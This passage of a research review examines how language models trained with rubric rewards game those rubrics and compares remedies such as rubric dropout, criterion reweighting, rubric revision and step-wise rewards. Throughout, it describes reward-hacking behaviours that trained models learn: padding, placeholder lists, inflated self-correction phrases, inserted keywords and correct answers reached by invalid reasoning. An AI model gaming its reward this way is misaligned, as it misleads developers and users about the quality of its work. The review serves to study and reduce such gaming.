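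### Checking criteria against preferences

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) builds general rubrics meant for many prompts and tests their criteria against people's choices between pairs of answers. A model reads each pair and lists 5 to 15 ways the answers differ. Repeated merging then reduces thousands of these differences to about 20 criteria.

Roy and colleagues audited six sources of rubrics on four things: whether the criteria are well formed, whether judges agree on them, whether they help a judge predict preferences, and whether an attacker can get high scores while violating the criteria's purpose. No source was best on all four. AgentEval's rubrics produced the most agreement between judges (an alpha of 0.58), but Auto-Rubric's were the hardest to game.

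The first repair drops criteria that don't help predict which answer people prefer. For example, answers often differ in length, but if people prefer the longer one only half the time, a criterion about length doesn't help predict their choice. Dropping such criteria raised accuracy in predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, about the same as Auto-Rubric's 68.7%. One of the four preference datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by AI models, so the figure doesn't reflect only human choices.

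The second repair rewrites criteria using more information than disagreement between judges. The editing model receives answers that the judge wrongly accepted or rejected, and may add a limit such as a maximum score for answers with invented facts. The repair keeps an edit only if it makes the criterion harder to fool without lowering agreement by more than a set amount. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519.

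### Training the writer and the judge together

All these methods prompt existing models to write criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write them. Its system, Rubric-ARM, uses two copies of Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric from the prompt, and the other, the judge, uses the rubric to choose between two answers. Training alternates between them, starting with the judge. Each earns a point when the judge picks the answer that the preference data marks as better, and the judge earns a little more for addressing every criterion.

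Accuracy averaged 74.8% over ten tests, compared with 70.1% for a similar pair trained separately by imitation and 58.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training. When the rubric writer was trained first, the average fell to 72.4%, but about 70% of that drop came from one test of precise instruction following.

Because the rubric writer and the judge share a reward, both models can learn the same mistake. If the preference data favours long answers, for example, the writer can learn to include criteria for broad coverage while the judge learns to credit the longer answer with it, and both get more reward. The writer can't name the winner in the rubric because it isn't given the two answers. But the reward doesn't check whether the criteria are true or whether the judge reached its choice by applying them.

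Xu and colleagues don't directly test whether Rubric-ARM's rubric writer and judge learned only a shared quirk, but some results suggest that they learned more. When Rubric-ARM supplied the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of IFEval prompts with every instruction met rose from 72.5% to 76.2% on the strict measure, and programs check those instructions. Yang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they gave Rubric-ARM's rubrics to a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Accuracy was 68.5%, below the 70.1% for rubrics drafted directly by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rubrics may depend on the judge trained alongside their writer, or an 8-billion-parameter model may write worse criteria about maths and safety. Pairing each half of Rubric-ARM with a partner trained on other data would help to tell these explanations apart.

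### Experts against models

Few studies directly compare generated rubrics with expert-written ones. The training studies above compare generated rubrics mainly with other generated rubrics. Dhole comes closer by using physicians' rubrics for HealthBench questions as the reference for generated ones. But a generated rubric can differ from a physician's because it misses something important or because it includes a good point the physician left out, and only an expert can tell which.

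The clearest measured difference, found by Mahmoud and colleagues, is that physicians gave absence criteria more weight than models did. Having a model add detail to human criteria doesn't reliably help. In Sharma and colleagues' test, judges agreed less with experts when they used criteria that a model had elaborated.

In a fair comparison, researchers would train the same model twice on the same prompts with the same judge, once with physicians' criteria and once with model-written criteria. Other physicians would then choose between the answers. HealthBench has enough conversations for a small version of this experiment if the researchers hold some back for the final test.

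## Which changes to rubrics or training reduce gaming, and by how much?

Randomly leaving out criteria during training has the most direct evidence of reducing gaming. Late in training, it raised a reference judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model by about 2 points on a medical test and 7 on a science test, but both scores still fell from their peaks. Other studies that revised the rubric during training or rewarded individual reasoning steps report better answers but provide less evidence about whether gaming fell. A stronger training judge also helps, although Mahmoud and colleagues found that it can't protect against faults the rubric leaves out.

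### Leaving out criteria at random

When a rubric stays the same throughout training, a shortcut that works once keeps working. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer says. Their method removes a random share *f* of a prompt's criteria before calculating the reward, and chooses again at the next training step:

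$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here *w*ₖ is a criterion's weight, *s*ₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, and *m*ₖ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. Dropout always keeps at least three criteria. It requires no extra judging because the judge still grades the whole rubric in one call. Tests of the model always use the full rubric.

All answers to a prompt are graded with the same criteria dropped. If the dropped criteria differed between answers, two identical answers that meet one criterion and fail another could score 1 and 0, because one was graded only on the first criterion and the other only on the second. Dropping the same criteria also gives every answer in the group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO standardizes the scores.

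On average, dropout doesn't change which answers come out ahead. It multiplies every answer's expected lead over its group by 1 − *f*, and GRPO removes that common factor. What dropout adds is noise. If *d*ₖ is the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion *k* and the group's average, and each criterion drops out independently, the variance of the answer's lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k (w_k d_k)^2$$

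Suppose one answer is 6 points ahead of its group on a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of six. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first answer and about 1.2 for the second. Noisy signals slow learning, so the model should be slower to learn a trick that raises its score on one criterion than a change that raises its score on many.

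Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and the formula describes scores before GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation. The formula also suggests that dropout may do little to slow padding that raises several criteria at once. The padded warfarin answer in an earlier section gained points on three criteria, and under the formula a gain like that resembles broad improvement more than a trick.

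### How much dropout helped

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the reference judge. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the model's answers on either HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, or 368 ResearchQA research questions that were not in the training data.

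Without dropout, the 8B model's reference score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600. Over-crediting here is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected.

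| Model and test | Reference score: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Over-crediting: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 57.6 | 53.2 | 55.3 |
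| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 45.4 | 44.1 |

Dropout lowered over-crediting in all 12 comparisons and raised the reference score in 11, with one tie. This is slightly weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be, because both dropout runs in each row share the same baseline. The score on the training rubrics hardly changed, so the gain didn't come from simply training less.

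A lot of gaming remained even in the best of these runs, where more than a quarter of the criteria were over-credited. On ResearchQA, the 8B model with 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so dropout prevented only about a quarter of the decline. Training for two full passes through the data, instead of about 1.3, didn't close the gap between the runs with and without dropout.

Most of the individual gains also come from single runs. The exception is the 4B model on medical prompts, where the researchers ran 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as no dropout. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 8B model's 2-point gain on the same test. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance.

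The differences between dropout rates are also too small to establish which rate is best. On HealthBench-Hard, the 8B model scored 28.7 with 20% dropout, 29.2 with 30%, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%. Yang and colleagues recommend 30% to 50%. A rate of 60% may leave too few criteria to describe a good answer.

Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout did. The 8B model without dropout reached 67.5 on ResearchQA at its best checkpoint, about 10 points above the late average with 50% dropout. Picking the best checkpoint on the test itself slightly inflates that figure, though not by 10 points. Early stopping needs a signal, either from an expensive reference judge or from a cheaper one such as the self-internalization gap. Dropout is more useful when neither is available, because it reduces the score lost by stopping too late.

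### Dropping near-duplicates together

Many rubrics state the same requirement several times in different words. If each of *r* copies drops out independently with probability *f*, they all drop out with probability *f*ʳ. With three copies and 50% dropout, that is only 12.5%, so the model usually still earns credit for the behaviour. Block Dropout, also by Yang and colleagues, groups similar criteria and removes each group as a unit, which raises the probability of losing all the copies to *f*, or 50%.

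The researchers formed the groups once, before training, by comparing numerical representations of the criteria's text. One rubric covers the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria are different wordings of the same point, that the injury becomes rare after about age five, and they form one group.

At the same 50% rate, Block Dropout beat independent dropout on both tests and at all three model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points of reference score. It also lowered over-crediting by 1.3 to 3.4 points more than independent dropout did. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4B model on medical prompts, comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, independent dropout was ahead by 1.1 points, so Block Dropout's average lead across the two pairs of runs is less than 1 point.

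Neither version fixes a bad criterion. The same rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses of each of two names for the condition. A model can meet both requirements by inserting the words. Dropout only reduces how often the model is rewarded for this, while deleting the criteria would remove the reward entirely.

### Giving more weight to informative criteria

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reweights criteria instead of removing some at random. Its method, POW3R, gives more weight during training to criteria on which the model's current answers differ. If all 16 answers to the warfarin question tell the user to go to hospital, the criterion requiring that advice can't separate them, however important it is. Evaluation still uses the original weights. POW3R beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same performance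 in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps.

In *Rubric Dropout*, however, POW3R did worse than ordinary GRPO. Late in training, the 8B model averaged 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard with POW3R, 28.2 with ordinary GRPO and 30.1 with 50% dropout. POW3R trailed ordinary GRPO at every matched checkpoint, and its over-crediting was slightly higher (42.2% against 40.4%). Its best checkpoint was about as good as ordinary GRPO's, so most of the difference arose after the peak.

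A possible explanation is that a shortcut first appears in only some of the answers in a group. Verdicts on the criterion it exploits would then vary, and POW3R would give that criterion more weight just as the model is learning to game it. But this was one run of a simplified POW3R. The version tested couldn't balance weights within categories, because RubricHub's criteria have no category labels, and it didn't smooth weights over time as the original does.

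*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) has results in the opposite direction. Its reported differences, when combined, put POW3R about 0.9 points above ordinary GRPO. The two findings may be compatible, because this comparison used rubric scores, while Yang and colleagues used a reference judge on a separate benchmark late in training. A method can help a model learn both the rubric and the judge's mistakes faster.

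The paper's own method predicts from a criterion's text how difficult it is and how well it separates answers. It scored another 0.8 points above POW3R. Its typical answers were also shorter than ordinary GRPO's for every combination of dataset and model, by an average of 11% to 48%, depending on the model. This is encouraging because padding is a common way to game a rubric, but a shorter answer can still earn undeserved credit.

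### Adding penalties and outside checks

Researchers who know how a model is likely to game a rubric can add criteria against it. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark and training method for following instructions, uses a fixed set of negative criteria, which Yang and colleagues describe as penalties for known failures. The same list can apply to every prompt, but someone has to write it, and it covers only the failures they anticipated.

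A penalty also has to remove more points than the fault adds. The padded warfarin answer scored 20 out of 20, and the short one scored 12. A penalty for irrelevant facts would have to exceed 8 points to make the padded answer score lower, yet the most important criterion in that rubric, sending the user to hospital, is worth only 6. Goel and colleagues applied a full-point deduction to overlong research plans, which was large enough to cancel any such gain.

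A penalty's effect also depends on when it is added, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with each other. If every answer in a group contains irrelevant facts, they all lose the same number of points and the penalty doesn't change the advantages. A penalty added once every answer has the fault may therefore have no effect until the model happens to write an answer without it.

Another option is to have a program check some criteria instead of the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to extract a value from the answer and compare it with the correct one, while a judge grades other criteria in the same training run. For code, Chen and colleagues' StitchCUDA combines a rubric with running the code, so code that satisfies the criteria but doesn't work earns no net reward. These checks prevent over-crediting where they apply, but a program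 can't assess criteria such as whether an answer explains the bleeding risk clearly.

### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric written before training may not cover faults that appear only later. Chen and colleagues report that DR Tulu (2025), a system for training research agents, adds negative rules as gaming emerges. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (2025) instead refines criteria by comparing answers.

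Revising a rubric can also help when every answer in a group gets the same score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that these ties almost always occurred because all the answers met every criterion. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, even if the answers differ in ways the rubric doesn't cover. New criteria can restore the signal by giving those answers different scores.

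But revision only responds to what the model has already done. Suppose researchers update the rubric every 50 steps, and at step 110 the model starts adding cheerful sign-offs that raise its score. Training reinforces them for another 40 steps before the next update, which can add a rule against them only if a person or model has noticed the problem. RubricArmor tries to avoid this delay by attacking the rubric before training, and it criticizes revision methods for relying on available answers instead of answers that deliberately exploit the rubric. But an attacker can guess wrong about what the model will learn, so the two approaches could complement each other.

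The rubric may also drift towards whatever is easy for the model to satisfy. Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric to prevent this. After each stage of training, a model may rewrite a criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording must bring the judge's grades closer to those of a panel of reference judges on separate answers, and a reviewer must confirm that the requirement is unchanged. MetaRubric can therefore fix criteria that the judge misapplies, but it doesn't supply missing ones. During training, it revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria at least once.

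For each criterion, MetaRubric also has the judge give separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether there is evidence to support it, and counts only the lowest. In the earlier stent example, an answer that never asks where the patient lives should get 0 for content and therefore 0 overall, even if the judge scores satisfaction generously. The protection is incomplete because the same judge gives all three scores. As an additional check, a small reader model answers multiple-choice questions using only the trained model's answer, and its success adds to the reward.

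Fan and Yoon tested this on PubMedQA, whose yes/no/maybe questions have known answers, and on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, with GPT-5.5 as judge. They also compared three other training algorithms, which change how the model learns from a reward. The table shows the best of the three in each row.

| Model and test | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
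| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

On PubMedQA, MetaRubric scores 6 to 20 points higher than GRPO, which is the paper's main emphasis, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than the best alternative algorithm. On HealthBench-Hard, it scores between 0.3 points lower and 0.7 points higher than the best alternative. Each result comes from one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

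Revising the criteria and their weights seems to matter most. Freezing both lowered the 4B model's score on HealthBench-Hard by 3.2 points, to about 9.9. That is below ordinary GRPO, even though the evidence checks and reader questions were still in place. Removing the evidence checks instead lowered the score by 1.2 points.

However, a fresh 4B model trained on the final rubric, without further revisions, scored only 9.0, compared with 8.8 before training. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria adapted to the mistakes a model makes late in training may suit it poorly at the start. If so, to get the benefit, developers would have to repeat the revisions and pay for the reference panel for every model they train. The main results are also benchmark scores, so they don't show how much over-crediting remained after training with MetaRubric.

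### Rewarding individual reasoning steps

In maths, each rubric criterion can be linked to a specific step of a solution. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding *xy* + 1/(*xy*) when *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4. A correct solution multiplies the two equations to get 12, expands the left side to *xy* + 2 + 1/(*xy*), and subtracts 2 to get 10. A solution that omits the 2 gives 12, even though the multiplication is correct. An ordinary reward lowers the probability of that whole solution, including the correct step.

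A judge graded the steps in about 1,000 solutions by an 8B model. It rated 18% of the steps wrong in solutions with correct answers, and 50% of the steps correct in solutions with wrong answers.

The step-wise method has the judge decide whether a solution meets each criterion and which step the verdict belongs to. It compares the points for that step with the points for the same-numbered step in other solutions, and applies the result only to the words in that step:

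$$\text{advantage of a token} = \text{advantage from the final answer} + \text{advantage from its step}$$

Xie and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and compared this method with Rubrics as Rewards, which gives the whole solution one rubric score. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 72.5% for the 8B model and from 73.1% to 75.8% for the 32B model. Accuracy is stronger evidence of real improvement than a rubric score because the problems have known answers.

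The evidence about gaming comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a maths competition. The table covers 32 solutions to each problem. The researchers looked for solutions that loop, by restarting, repeating themselves or correcting themselves more than 20 times. They argue that whole-solution rubrics encourage looping by rewarding visible effort.

| 8B model | Solutions that loop | Self-correction phrases per solution |
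|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Whole-solution rubric reward | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Step-wise rubric reward | 26.5% | 14.8 |

Step-wise rewards reduced looping compared with whole-solution rewards. But the untrained model looped the most, so the overall rate of looping isn't evidence that rubrics caused it. The large increase in self-correction phrases is better evidence of gaming. However, a model trained only on final answers might also have learned to keep checking its work, so it would be a useful comparison.

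The share of solutions with both a correct answer and entirely correct steps rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 46.7% (14 of 30). This second result is much less certain because it used only one solution per problem.

A solution can still raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric when the rubric and the final answer have separate terms, although Xie and colleagues claim it can't. Suppose half of eight solutions have the right answer, so a wrong answer contributes about −1. If the judge wrongly credits a step in one wrong solution, but not the matching step in the other seven solutions, that step can get +2.6 from the rubric term. The total is then positive, so training would reinforce the step even though the answer is wrong. Separating the terms does keep judge errors out of the comparison of final answers. In the paper's own test, merging the terms lowered average accuracy by only 0.5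 points.

The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with two of the authors on 89% of verdicts and 81% of step assignments. Replacing it with the much smaller Qwen3-4B reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 71.0%, still above the whole-solution method. The type of task is a larger obstacle, because the method needs numbered steps and has so far only worked on maths and code with checkable results, while a medical answer may have neither numbered steps nor a checkable result.

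### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Gaming can also occur when a program checks the final answer. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) found "miracle steps", where a solution jumps from invalid reasoning to the right answer. They suspect that the model had partly memorized some of these answers. When they made it answer without intermediate steps, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faulty reasoning.

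One remedy is a rubric for each problem, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with criteria such as a justified link between steps. A 4-billion-parameter judge learned to reproduce Gemini's scores and then graded each whole solution from 0 to 10 during training. Individual steps didn't receive separate rewards, even though the rubrics covered them.

The researchers trained one 4B model with this reward and another with a reward for correct final answers alone. On AIME 2024, they let each model try every problem 1,024 times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt had a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The share solved rose from 26.7% with the answer-only reward to 62.6% with the rubric. Across four benchmarks, the type of faulty reasoning also changed:

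| Fault in a solution with the correct answer | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Ignores a condition, such as not dividing by zero | 232 | 113 |
| Makes an unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Contains an error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise in the last row to longer, more detailed solutions, which contain more places for a small mistake. They argue that the extra length isn't gaming because longer solutions were less likely to be correct. But that correlation may exist only because hard problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more errors.

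In this study, Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the judge, and checked the reasoning in the final test. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, which makes the large drop in miracle steps more believable. Counting a problem as solved after one success in 1,024 attempts is still generous to both models, because a single mistaken approval is enough. The training judge was also imperfect, since 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10 reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

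### Which remedies have been compared?

Researchers have tested few of these methods against each other. Fan and Yoon say that many related projects hadn't released their training code, which prevented comparisons under the same conditions.

| Remedy | Compared with | Main result | How the test was graded | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | No dropout, POW3R | Higher late scores, less over-crediting | Reference judge | None |
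| Block Dropout | Rubric Dropout | Small further gains | Reference judge | Grouping criteria once |
| POW3R | Ordinary GRPO | Higher rubric scores, faster training | Full rubric with original weights | Recalculating weights |
| MetaRubric | GRPO and three other algorithms | Higher medical scores | Known answers, GPT-5.5 | Revisions, reference panel, reader model |
| Step-wise rewards | Whole-solution rubrics and other training methods | More correct answers, less looping | Known answers, counts of repetition | Judging and assigning every step |
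| Rubrics against miracle steps | Reward for the final answer | Fewer faulty solutions | Known answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Writing rubrics, training a judge |

The published scores can't replace the missing comparisons because they were graded differently. Yang and colleagues report scores of about 28 to 30 for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench-Hard, using the whole rubric with Claude as judge. Fan and Yoon report about 7 to 10 for a model of the same name and size, using only the accuracy criteria with GPT-5.5 as judge. The gap of about 20 points therefore doesn't show that dropout works better than MetaRubric.

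The remedies address different problems, so combining them is an obvious next step, but they could interfere with each other. With 50% dropout, a new penalty for recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin would be missing from half the training steps, and nothing in those steps would discourage that advice. Yang and colleagues suggest giving each criterion its own dropout rate, set to zero for those that must always count, but they haven't tested this.
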